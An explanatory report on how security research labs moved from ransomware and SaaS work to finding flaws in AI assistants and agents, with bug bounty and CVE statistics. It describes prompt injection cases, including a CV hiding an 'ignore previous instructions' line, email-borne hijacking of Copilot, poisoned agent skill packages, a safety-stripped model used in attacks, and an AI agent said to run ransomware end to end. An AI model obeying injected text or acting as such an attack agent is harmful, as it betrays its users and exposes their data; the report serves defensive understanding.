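# How security research teams moved from SaaS and ransomware to finding vulnerabilities in AI products

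## What did these teams study before, and what is an AI product to them?

Many companies that sell security products and services also run a vendor research lab, which studies attacks and software flaws, publishes its findings and uses them to improve the company's products. For years these labs wrote mainly about ransomware gangs, spies, cloud applications and bugs in ordinary software. Since about 2023 they have increasingly studied AI products. An AI product is what a developer builds around a model: the chat assistant or agent, the tools it connects to and the software that serves it.

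Much of the public evidence about this change comes from the labs themselves, and many of them belong to companies that sell AI security. These companies give away most of their research, so it helps to know how they earn money from it.

### What a lab does for its company

The most direct benefit of this research is better detection. A detection is a rule that makes a security product raise an alarm or block an action, and writing one requires knowing what attackers do. Trellix's *Transforming Threat Actor Research into a Strong Defense Strategy* follows the process for RansomHub, a ransomware group. Trellix's analysts collected the group's scripts and commands and found three names in them: Zerologon, a Microsoft flaw that gives an intruder control of a whole Windows network; TDSSKiller, a legitimate clean-up tool that attackers misuse to switch off defences; and EDRKillShifter, which disables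 security software. The group's pattern is to disable the security product, then exploit a well-known flaw that the product would otherwise have caught. Trellix's engineers use such findings to write rules, test them as they would any other code and release them to customers. They prefer rules about behaviour to lists of bad files, because attackers can alter a file in seconds but cannot easily change how they work.

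Research also becomes named product features. Symantec's *Meet the Threat Hunters Who Alert Security Teams To What’s Coming* describes how data scientists trained a feature called Incident Prediction on more than 500,000 attack sequences from the lab's investigations. Symantec claims that it predicts an intruder's next four or five moves with "up to 100% confidence", which describes only the best case. Research and product development are also closely linked at Varonis, a data-security company, where one of the research directors runs the team responsible for the detection engine.

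Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial firms. They argued that the commercial reports are primarily marketing for paid intelligence and protection services. Customers cannot easily measure how good a security company is, so companies show off difficult investigations. A researcher at one prominent firm told them that a case needs something unique to be reported publicly, such as a new flaw or an unusual tactic. A high-profile victim also makes a public report more likely. Attacks on charities and dissidents, who buy little security, rarely appeared in the reports. The study predates the move to AI products, but the preference for novelty it documents is a reason not to read a lab's blog as a fair sample of what attackers do.

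### Three older lines of work

Labs do two kinds of research that are easy to confuse. Threat intelligence is the study of who is attacking, how, and against whom, based on the traces attackers leave. Vulnerability research starts from a product and is the search for flaws in it, whether or not attackers have exploited them. Elastic Security Labs, which has more than 40 researchers, lists malware, ransomware and adversary groups among its subjects. Labs of that size commonly do some of both kinds of research.

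Ransomware analysis is part of threat intelligence. In Varonis' *Hive Ransomware Analysis*, last updated in February 2023, the company's forensics team reconstructed an attack on a customer by a user of Hive, a ransomware kit whose makers let other criminals deploy it. The attacker broke into a Microsoft Exchange email server through a set of flaws called ProxyShell and left a hidden script there for running commands. The attacker then stole the network administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts in its place), searched for backup servers and files with "password" in their names, and encrypted the machines. The attack took less than 72 hours. Varonis published the attacker's network addresses and file fingerprints so that others could look for them, along with patching advice and an offer of a product demonstration.

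SaaS (software as a service) means applications such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365 that a provider runs and customers reach over the internet. Many of its worst exposures come from settings and permissions. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) describes one such case in Microsoft Power Apps, a service for building simple websites on top of company data. A site could offer its data lists through a public feed, and anyone could read them unless the customer had switched on a separate permission setting, which was off by default. An analyst at UpGuard, which sells tools for avoiding data breaches, noticed a site with exposed lists in May 2021. The team then gathered the addresses of other Power Apps sites and checked each for open lists. It notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself, of exposures totalling 38 million records. Indiana's chief information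 officer accused UpGuard of looking for flaws to win business. UpGuard denied this, citing a notification email that disclaimed any sales pitch.

Finding zero-days is the most prestigious of the older specialities. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker has not yet patched, or did not know about, when someone finds or exploits it. DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021) describes how a research team at the company began reviewing Exchange in October 2020. In December the team found a flaw that let an outsider bypass the login and act as administrator, then a second that let an administrator write files anywhere on the server. Together, the two flaws let an outsider run any command on an Exchange server in its default configuration without a password.

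The same case shows the difference between the two kinds of research. When DEVCORE reported the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January 2021, it knew how they worked but did not know of anyone using them. Volexity, another security firm, started from intrusions it had seen, which relied on undocumented Exchange flaws. Krebs on Security (2021), a journalist's site, dates that sighting to 6 January, while Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, dates the first attacks to 3 January, before Microsoft had DEVCORE's report. DEVCORE did not confirm until March that the attackers had been using the flaw it had found.

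### How a flaw becomes public

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each has its own identifier, such as CVE-2021-26855 for DEVCORE's first Exchange flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record for each flaw so that people know they are discussing the same one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the programme, and partner organisations, many of them software makers, issue the identifiers. In *What is CVE?*, CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre, advises anyone with an unpublished flaw to ask the software's maker for an identifier if the maker is a partner. An entry means that someone has disclosed the flaw, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

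Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the maker and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. DEVCORE sent Microsoft its findings and a working exploit, and Microsoft confirmed the findings three days later. DEVCORE then set a 120-day deadline for going public, which gave Microsoft a reason to hurry. Microsoft planned a patch for 9 March and brought it forward to 3 March. DEVCORE held back the technical details until August, which gave customers time to install the patch.

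Reporting a problem to the product's maker works less well when the maker does not consider it a flaw. Microsoft closed UpGuard's report on Power Apps after five days, saying the product was working as designed. UpGuard spent the following weeks contacting the affected organisations itself, and Microsoft later turned the permission setting on by default for new sites. UpGuard accepted that the problem was not strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that makers should handle such problems through the same process as vulnerabilities, because only a change to the product would fix them.

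A bug bounty pays outside researchers for valid reports of flaws, and hacking contests similarly offer prizes. *From Pwn2Own 2021* (Tsai, 2021) describes the Exchange attack that won Tsai, a DEVCORE researcher, $200,000 at one such contest in April 2021. The attack used ProxyShell, the set of flaws through which the Hive user later entered the Varonis customer's network. Microsoft had released patches in April and May 2021, so the flaws were no longer zero-days by the time of the Hive attack, but the victim had not installed the patches.

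### The four layers of an AI product

An AI product is partly familiar to a researcher with this background. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Four layers are enough to sort the flaws: the model, the assistant or agent, the connected tools and data, and the AI infrastructure. One example of an AI product is a recruiter's assistant that reads and scores job applicants' CVs, described in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

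The *model* is the trained network that turns the text of the CV into a score and a comment. An outsider can send it prompts and look for wording that draws out forbidden answers or passages of its training data. If the model is closed, outsiders can see only its replies. If the developer has released the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, anyone can download the model and examine its internals, and the developer can no longer fix the copies that people have downloaded.

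The *assistant* is the application around the model. Its developers write standing instructions ("score whether this CV meets our requirements") and decide what other text the model receives and what happens to its answer. A tester with an ordinary account can submit a doctored CV and see whether the score changes. The assistant becomes an AI agent when the model can call tools and take actions, often with a user's or company's permissions.

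*Connected tools and data* are whatever the assistant can reach, such as the recruiter's mailbox, a calendar and the database of applicants. Many products connect to these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Much as in SaaS research, researchers ask whose permissions the assistant uses and whether one person's text can cause it to open another person's files. A researcher can test this safely by using her own test accounts for both people.

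All of this runs on *AI infrastructure*, the conventional software around a model. It includes the serving engines that load the model and answer requests, the gateways that route those requests, workflow builders, model files and hosting platforms. Much of it is open source, so an outsider can install a copy, read the code and look for the same mistakes that DEVCORE looked for in Exchange. But she cannot properly test another company's installation without permission.

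AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it, to find security flaws, harmful behaviour or both. For some time it developed separately from conventional security work. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional ones did. They conclude that the two kinds of red teaming should merge, because an attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whichever discipline it belongs to. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC, so a conclusion that puts AI testing within cybersecurity suits their institution. They acknowledge that others consider AI a different kind of technology and therefore want separate reporting centres and bounties for its flaws.

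### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, has no exact counterpart in the older work. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. Indirect injection requires no access to the assistant, because the attacker places the text in content that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a CV. For example, a job applicant attempts indirect injection if she hides a line in her CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview.

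Security researchers tend to compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the agency, thinks the comparison is misleading. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Training and filters make the attack harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate it.

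He prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for him. On this view, the damage depends on the connected tools, and at worst the attacker can do whatever direct access to them would allow. If the assistant only scores CVs, a doctored one can at most win an undeserved interview, but if it can also search the mailbox and send messages, the same trick might steal other applicants' data. He therefore advises developers to limit what an assistant can do while it handles a stranger's text. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and his advice carries some weight because his agency has no such product to sell.

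### Three activities that share a name

People use "AI security research" for at least three activities. The first is finding flaws in AI products, such as getting an email assistant to leak a mailbox. The second is using AI to find flaws in software, such as having a model search a web browser's source code for bugs, and the browser need not contain any AI. The third is tracking attackers who use AI, such as by analyzing malware that relies on a model, which is a new subject for threat intelligence. People confuse the three partly because the same labs publish all of them side by side. Below its Hive article, for example, Varonis links to one post on hijacking chatbots in Google's Dialogflow and to another on Dolphin X, a data-stealing program with an AI feature that helps criminals pick out victims.

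The number of new CVEs can be mistaken for a measure of a different activity. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026), a tool from a threat-intelligence vendor, counts 10,536 in August 2026, up from 3,629 a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) links the strain on the programme to AI, so the rise may partly reflect the use of models to find bugs. Even that inference needs care, because a few organisations can raise the count by publishing more. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that publications from January to April ran 46% above forecast and traced nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had scaled up their activity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an earlier case in which the Linux project gained the right to issue identifiers in 2024 and began assigning them to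 thousands of bug fixes.

The August total doesn't show how many of the flaws were in AI products, because it also counts flaws in products such as browsers, routers and databases. It doesn't show what attackers are doing either. A criminal who uses a chatbot to draft phishing emails adds nothing to the catalogue, and a bug that a model finds in a database adds one entry even if no one ever exploits it.

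## How have particular teams changed their work?

A lab's own publications show its work better than the number of new CVEs does, though a lab can give one flaw with a catchy name more space on its blog than a year of routine rule-writing. Readers can still use the publications' dates and titles to compare what a team wrote about before AI products with what it writes about now.

### Zenity: from office apps to agents

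Zenity began by securing low-code software, which lets office workers build applications by dragging components around a screen, with little or no code. One example is Microsoft's Power Apps, whose open data lists UpGuard reported in 2021. VentureBeat's *Zenity raises $5M for low-code/no-code security* dates the company's launch to April 2021 and names its founders as Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury, who had worked together on Microsoft's Azure cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding* (2021) describes the product as a governance and security platform for low-code applications.

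Zenity was still pitching security for low-code development in September 2023, more than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. It claimed to have the world's first platform of this kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli security governance platform startup Zenity raises $16.5M* (2023). The founders said that at Microsoft they had seen companies struggle to control the applications and automations their own staff were building.

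Zenity publicly turned to AI at Black Hat USA 2024, one of the largest security conferences. Its researchers showed that an attacker could take over Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's email and files, by sending an email for it to read. *Michael Bargury*, Zenity's list of its co-founder's posts, includes materials for two talks from the conference, "Living off Microsoft Copilot" and "15 Ways to Break Your Copilot", and a release of research on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building assistants. The move to AI was a small change for Zenity, partly because an assistant that a sales department builds in Copilot Studio raises much the same questions as an app it builds: what company data it can reach, and whether anyone in security has looked at it.

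Zenity worked on both low-code and AI security for a while. Bargury spoke about securing staff-built applications at BlueHat 2024, Microsoft's security conference. At the RSAC conference in 2025 he gave one talk on the same subject and another called "Your Copilot Is My Insider". Zenity's *Talks* page still gives its theme as "no-code and GenAI application security". In the posts he listed after RSAC, low-code no longer appears in the titles. The posts cover a malicious change to Amazon's Q assistant, attacks on company AI that need no click from the victim, and attackers who plant harmful add-ons for agents. His biography above the list still describes Zenity as a company that lets business users build applications safely.

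By 2026 the company had also changed how it described itself. In CTech's *Zenity*, an interview in a series about Israeli security researchers, it calls itself a "security and governance platform for AI agents". It had 260 employees at the time, including about 40 researchers, about 10 of whom were on the red team, and had recently raised $125 million.

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, Zenity's director of security research, told CTech that when a significant AI product comes out, the team stops its other work to investigate it, "usually disclosing the first vulnerability within a week". He said the team works quickly because Zenity's customers, many of them very large companies, adopt new AI releases within a month, and the company needs protections ready by then. He added that the researchers' understanding of what could go wrong determines what the product must do. The team also spends months analyzing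 some technologies in detail, he said. One example is its 2026 work on agentic browsers, web browsers with an AI agent that can read pages and act on them.

The one-week figure comes from Zenity and measures only speed. A quick first report may concern a minor flaw, or one that the product's maker refuses to accept as a flaw. In its description of the team, Zenity calls the Copilot attack the industry's first indirect prompt injection to affect "real-world environments", but Ishay Sharbat said in the same interview that academics had already demonstrated such attacks. He said the new part was doing real harm through a product that large companies used.

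### Varonis: AI beside malware and cloud flaws

Varonis' *Threat Research*, the archive of the company's lab, has dated posts going back to early 2022, which allows a closer comparison. Ransomware was one of several subjects in the lab's older work. In 2022 alone, Varonis published on Hive, LockBit and SolidBit, and on the leak of internal chats from the Conti gang.

Varonis researchers also studied SaaS. In one project from around 2021, they looked for company installations of Jira, a tool for tracking work, that outsiders could open. They found 689, with 75,629 work items containing email addresses, web links and similar details. In May 2022 Varonis showed that attackers could fake the customised web addresses that companies use on Box, Zoom and Google Docs, which makes a phishing link look like an internal one.

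Counting the dated titles by year gives the following picture.

| Year | Posts | On AI products | On ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 (to 23 September) | 35 | 12 | 1 |

These are minimum counts because they leave out most of October and all of November 2025, and perhaps a post or two from early 2026. The 12 posts on AI products in 2026 include two that another reader might not count: one on the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, and one on tricking Anthropic's Claude into writing ransomware.

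Varonis's own category labels would be a worse guide. The label "AI Security" also covers posts on Dolphin X, the data-stealing program, and on a training exercise about Microsoft's login system, but not the January 2026 post on Reprompt, an attack on Copilot. Varonis labeled an October 2025 post about stealing data through Salesforce's AI agents "Ransomware."

The table shows that ransomware had already faded from the archive by 2024, when the lab published nothing on AI products, so AI products cannot have displaced it, at least at first. The lab's posts that year covered Varonis findings in Salesforce and SharePoint, urgent flaws in other companies' software, and breaches at firms such as Dropbox and Sisense. AI products may have taken some room from other subjects since then. The lab published 39 posts on other subjects in roughly ten months of 2025 and 23 in just under nine months of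 2026, though 23 is still more than it published in all of 2024.

The lab wrote about AI as a tool for criminals before it wrote about attacks on AI products. In July 2023 Varonis described WormGPT, a text generator that criminals were using to write fraudulent business emails. The first post in the count about an AI product came in August 2025, when Varonis explained an attack on MCP servers. That post and the one on Salesforce's agents each explained a danger, and the lab doesn't claim a discovery in either summary.

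Varonis' *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, is the earliest post in the count to announce a flaw in an AI assistant that the lab had found itself. The flaw let an attacker steal personal data through Copilot once the victim clicked a link. *Reprompt* acknowledges earlier work by two competing security companies, Tenable on ChatGPT and LayerX on Perplexity, that used the same way of putting a prompt into a link.

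By August Varonis had published SearchLeak, a flaw in the business version of Copilot, and a study of four AI browsers. It had also reported flaws in Google's Dialogflow, Atlassian's assistant and an MCP server run by Amazon. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which the researchers say they found because Copilot revealed its own weaknesses in ordinary use. Seven of Varonis' twelve posts between 9 June and 18 August dealt with AI products.

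On 16 September Varonis described a way to steal passwords through a rogue login provider, and on 23 September it described AvisLoader, a Windows program that installs other malware and is built to survive when the authorities seize its web domains. Neither report was about AI products. In June Varonis's lab had also reported on decoy databases it set up in three companies' clouds to see who would attack and encrypt them.

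The bylines suggest that experienced researchers at Varonis added AI to their existing work and that the lab did not hand it to a separate group. Dolev Taler wrote about bugs in Visual Studio in 2023 and Outlook in 2024, and later wrote up Reprompt, SearchLeak and the Atlassian flaw. Between Reprompt and SearchLeak, he also published a method for making Windows security products hang on endless file paths. Daniel Kelley, who wrote about WormGPT in 2023, also wrote the AvisLoader post. Varonis's page introducing the lab profiles five of its leaders, and none of the profiles mentions AI. The specialities listed include cloud security, forensics and incident response.

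Several of the AI targets are also products the lab had already studied, now with an assistant added. The lab looked for exposed Jira data around 2021, and its 2026 finding, a flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo, could also expose Jira data. The lab first studied what a stranger could read directly, and later what a link could make the assistant read on an employee's behalf. Its work on Outlook and SharePoint similarly led towards Copilot, which draws on both.

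The older exposures still exist. Around 2021 Varonis warned that companies were leaving data open on Salesforce Communities, a service for building customer websites. In March 2026 it reported that a criminal group, ShinyHunters, was exploiting misconfigured sites on the same service, now called Experience.

A week after that warning, Varonis launched Atlas, a product for monitoring and controlling a company's AI systems. Reprompt had appeared two months earlier. Since March, each new flaw in an AI assistant has also helped Varonis make the case for Atlas, though the timing does not prove that the product plan directed the research.

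### Sysdig: following attackers through the cloud

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, came to AI through threat intelligence. Its researchers study intrusions into cloud systems, and they encountered AI in that work because intruders began to want it. The fullest account, *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026), is by a Sysdig employee, so it gives the company's own view of its history.

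In 2023 Sysdig's research team concluded that an average cloud attack, with no AI used by attackers or defenders, took ten minutes or less. Sysdig turned this into a target for defenders, with five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to work out what it is and five minutes to respond.

The link to AI products came in May 2024, when the team coined the word LLMjacking for using stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. The break-in is an ordinary cloud attack, and only what the attacker takes is new. Morin cites estimates from the time that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. By 2025, she writes, sellers were offering stolen access on a black market.

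The next change came because some companies began running models on their own machines, often with a program called Ollama, and left the servers open to the internet without a password. Morin gives an estimate of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in early 2026. In a recent case the team studied, an attacker used one victim's open server as the reasoning component of an automated hacking tool. The server ran a model with its safety training removed, so the model would not refuse the attacker's requests.

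The team's 2026 reports also cover attacks on other AI infrastructure, such as the workflow builder Langflow and the gateway LiteLLM. Such systems attract attackers because they often hold passwords and access keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases in one place, and because companies have put them online in a hurry. One report describes JadePuffer, which Sysdig calls the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from end to end.

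Sysdig can cite intrusions that it observed, which a lab that tests products in its own accounts cannot do, but its interpretation of them is less certain. Morin argues that an agent was in charge of some attacks because there were no pauses between steps and the commands contained explanatory notes that people rarely write in attack scripts. This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence about how much a person had prepared or decided beforehand, since a person could have given the agent detailed instructions.

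Her claim that attacks are accelerating also mixes two measurements. She writes that the 2023 figure of ten minutes for a cloud attack still "holds true" with AI-assisted attackers. But she says the time between a flaw's publication and its first use has shortened, and can now be hours. She recommends monitoring running systems for signs of attack as the foundation of a defence, and Sysdig sells tools that do this.

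### Google and Microsoft: threat analysts look at agents

The largest threat intelligence groups have a different starting point because they already track malware and hackers of every kind. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026) announced that Google Threat Intelligence Group and the malware-analysis team FLARE had developed detection rules for 11 newly tracked malware families. The same release also covered skill packages for OpenClaw, an AI agent that users run themselves. These add-ons teach the agent new tasks, and they can carry harmful instructions or code much as an infected program can.

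For analysts who inspect suspicious files, a skill package is one more type of file to inspect. The team continued to write malware rules every week. The release note shows how a threat intelligence team can take on AI products without changing its methods much, but one note is not enough to tell how Google divides its researchers' time.

Microsoft Threat Intelligence moved further from its usual work by doing vulnerability research. Its *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (June 2026) reported a flaw in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside GitHub's automated workflows. When the agent processed text from strangers, it could expose the passwords and keys that the workflow used.

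Zenity and Varonis became known in the field partly by attacking Microsoft's Copilot, while Microsoft's own analysts looked for flaws in a competitor's agent. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it also had a direct interest in the safety of the workflows.

### Noma: a lab with no older subject

Noma has worked on AI security from the start. According to CTech's *Noma*, another interview in the same series, its founders started the company in 2023 and brought it out of stealth in 2024. It now has about 150 employees and has raised $132 million. Its products find a company's AI systems, test them by attacking them, monitor them for attacks and control what they can access.

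Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told CTech that Noma Labs is "deliberately a small, very senior team". He didn't say how many people it has, so its size can't be compared directly with Zenity's 40 researchers. Noma dates its AI disclosures to the past two years, which puts the start of that work close to Zenity's shift to AI at Black Hat.

Even so, the lab's findings include both new and conventional kinds of flaw, so a team that studies only AI products still has to know the conventional ones. GitLost let an outsider's text in a public code repository lead an AI agent to reveal private code. GeminiJack did something similar to Google's Gemini Enterprise through a shared document. RufRoot, in a connector for an agent tool called Ruflo, let anyone run commands on the machine without logging in, the same kind of result that DEVCORE obtained against Exchange in 2020. Noma gives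 RufRoot a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

Ishay Sharbat told CTech that everyone is finding new flaws all the time and that it is getting harder to stand out. Levi told CTech that there are more questions than the existing teams can investigate. Both can be true, since many products may still be unexamined even if too many announcements are similar. Levi thinks labs are competing to be the first to identify a new class of flaw, and that showing that ten products share one mistaken assumption is more valuable than adding to a count of bugs.

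That is a sensible research goal, and it also fits the preference for novelty that Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay found in commercial threat reports. A lab that gains most from naming a new class of vulnerability has a reason to present a familiar flaw as the first example of one. Like David C, Noma argues that developers must contain prompt injection because they cannot simply patch it, but Noma also sells the controls for containing it.

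### Who replaced, added or followed

Zenity is the clearest case of a team replacing its earlier focus. Its whole business in 2023 was low-code security, and by 2026 it described itself entirely in terms of AI agents. The change is smaller than the new description suggests, because the company had always studied software that employees build and connect to company data without much supervision.

Varonis's lab added AI assistants to its research, finding flaws in them throughout 2026 while continuing to publish about malware, cloud databases and Windows. Google's February release likewise covered agent add-ons alongside ordinary malware. Both companies have customers who still need protection from the older attacks, so they have good reason to continue that work.

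Sysdig followed attackers as they moved from targeting cloud accounts in general to targeting the models and keys inside them. Some of Varonis's work shifted to AI when products it already studied, such as Jira, Outlook and Salesforce, gained assistants that could read the data the lab had always worried about. A researcher in that position can keep studying the same product and permissions and still end up working on AI.

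## How far has research effort moved across the field, and why?

Bug bounty platforms give a wider view of research effort than any one lab's blog, because thousands of outside researchers use them to report flaws in many companies' products. HackerOne, which runs one of these platforms, publishes yearly figures on AI flaws. It also sells AI red teaming, so it benefits when companies worry about those flaws.

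### Bug bounty figures

HackerOne (2026) found that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities grew by 222% in two years. Kara Sprague, the company's chief executive, told Zorz (2026) that the number of programmes that invite outsiders to test AI assets doubled in two years.

A 222% rise means 3.22 times as many reports. If both figures cover the same two years, the average programme with AI in scope received about 1.6 times as many AI reports as before, so a large part of the rise came from companies opening more AI products to testing.

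AI reports also grew much faster than bug reports in general. HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports of all kinds from July 2025 to June 2026. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gave about 84,900 for the previous twelve months, up 7% on the year before. These figures imply that the total rose by only about 16% in two years.

Most of the growth in AI reports may have happened more than a year ago. The 2025 report gave a one-year rise of 210%. If the two-year figure starts from the same base, AI reports grew by only about 4% in the year to June 2026.

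That 4% is doubtful, because HackerOne's two sets of figures don't fit together elsewhere. HackerOne (2025) said in a press release that 1,121 programmes had AI in scope, up 270% in a year, which implies about 300 the year before. Doubling 300 gives about 600 programmes in 2026, far fewer than 1,121. The most likely explanation is a change of definition, since the full 2025 report describes the 1,121 as programmes with AI in scope "or with a valid AI report", which is a looser test. If HackerOne also changed what it counts as an AI report, the two years aren't directly comparable. AI reports have clearly risen a great deal since 2024, but these figures can't show whether they are still rising quickly.

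HackerOne also counts more kinds of problems as AI vulnerabilities than most security labs do. It classed 35% of the 2025 increase as AI safety problems, such as unethical uses or unreliable output, and 65% as security problems, such as prompt injection. In the 2026 figures, reports of misinformation rose by 455%, and reports of system prompt leakage, in which an assistant reveals its developer's standing instructions, rose by 557%. Finding a false statement by a chatbot is quite different work from finding a way into a mailbox, though the false statement may still deserve a report.

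The company's surveys come closer to measuring people's effort. The share of researchers who said they focused on AI rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, when the survey had 1,825 respondents. But 96% of the 2025 respondents also worked on web applications, up slightly from the year before, so most of those who took up AI must have added it to their web work. The wording of the question also matters, since 41% of respondents said they were already testing AI assets, about twice the share that called AI a focus.

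In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents said they spend one to nine hours a week hacking and 29% said thirty or more, but the report doesn't divide those hours between AI and other targets. A researcher who tries a chatbot for one evening and another who works on agents every week could both say that they test AI.

Synack (2026), which sells security testing by a vetted group of hackers, reports that AI and language-model testing assignments on its platform rose by 120% in 2025. A count of assignments is closer to a measure of working time than a count of valid reports, because it includes the work of testers who find nothing. But it reflects what Synack's customers ordered, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether AI is now a large part of the company's testing or still a small one.

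### Counts of flaws in AI products

The public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVEs, covers far more software than a bounty platform. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at Trend Micro, a large security company that sells AI protection under the name TrendAI, searched the catalogue for flaws affecting AI. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, they selected candidates by keyword from 330,239 CVEs and had a language model check them. They found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. The growth rates below are calculated from their yearly totals.

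| Year | CVEs affecting AI systems | Change from previous year | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 194 | −3% | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 539 | +178% | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 569 | +6% | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 692 | +22% | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | +129% | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | +35% | 4.42% |

The count grew much faster in 2024 than in 2025, though Girnus and colleagues describe 2025 as a year of "sustained acceleration". They attribute the jump in 2021 to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its own software for building models. So the total can rise sharply when a company checks its own code, even if no outside lab has changed its work.

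About half of the 6,086 flaws concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Those drivers also run on computers that people use for games or video editing, so a researcher who reported one of these bugs may not have had AI in mind. The smaller categories are better evidence of interest in assistants and agents. CVEs in language-model tools and applications rose from 419 in 2024 to 756 in 2025, and those in agents rose from 74 to 263. MCP servers had 95 in 2025 and none the year before.

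The number of AI vulnerabilities counted can vary several-fold depending on what is included. *Patch, Track, Repeat*, from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, searched for product names such as Ollama, LangChain, PyTorch and ChatGPT, and warned that defining an AI vulnerability "isn't straightforward". Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) counted 935 flaws in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 in the earlier quarter, while Trend Micro's 2025 total averages more than 530 a quarter, so the two companies cannot be counting the same set of products.

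Kaspersky's figures also suggest that the new flaws are less serious on average. Its full press release, which EngineerIT (2026) reprinted, lists 119 critical flaws in the second quarter, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. Since the total rose tenfold, the critical share fell from roughly a quarter to about an eighth.

Any count of flaws in AI products for 2026 has to allow for the growth of the whole CVE catalogue. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 CVEs from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Flaws in AI products would therefore have to multiply by nearly 2.3 to keep the same share of the catalogue. The paper is a preprint, but some of the team work at the US standards agency NIST, and none of their institutions sells AI security.

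Before that surge, Trend Micro forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI flaws for 2026 and thought they might exceed 5% of all CVEs. With the larger CVE total, 5% would mean almost 4,500 AI flaws by the end of October. Even 3,600 would be a smaller share than in 2025. Kaspersky's tenfold rise is well above the general growth, so its narrower group of services probably did gain share.

It is also unclear how many of these flaws came from established research teams. Lbath and colleagues found that CVEs issued by makers for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties such as researchers and bounty companies rose 1.6 times. Among the CVEs that named a finder, 70% of credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. These figures cover all software, but they show how a catalogue can grow quickly while experienced teams keep working on their old subjects.

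A single popular product can also dominate a category. The pseudonymous security blogger Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, counted 265 flaws in the AI agent OpenClaw in the 69 days from 26 January 2026. Trend Micro counted 263 for all agents in the whole of 2025, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Jericho included flaws without a CVE. He criticised a website that tracked OpenClaw through CVEs alone because it showed eleven quiet days in February, although people had disclosed flaws on most of those days. CVE counts can also miss flaws in hosted assistants, because a provider can fix them on its own servers without requesting an identifier.

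Hacking contests are another sign of interest, though their categories mainly reflect what the organisers want people to study. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from outside researchers, also runs Pwn2Own, the series where Tsai won his prize for attacking Exchange. The 2025 Berlin contest was the first in the series with a category for AI infrastructure, and its targets included Nvidia's Triton, a serving engine. Girnus and colleagues expect more reports about such software now, and they say the same happened after earlier additions to the contest.

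Girnus and colleagues describe only 35 submissions of AI flaws to the Initiative, of which 15 concerned Nvidia and eight the Chinese company Tencent. Eight of the 35 (23%) were critical, compared with 11% of the scored AI flaws in the catalogue. They conclude that flaws from offensive research are more dangerous, but the difference could also arise because a programme that buys flaws has reason to choose serious ones.

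### Customers, investors and prizes

Customers' adoption of AI best explains the move. Zenity's researchers, for example, work quickly to keep pace with their customers' adoption. The bounty figures fit this explanation, because a company that deploys an assistant may add it to its bounty programme, which gives researchers permission to test it. In 2025, 78% of the HackerOne customers surveyed said they had become more concerned about AI risks in the past year, though only 99 customers responded.

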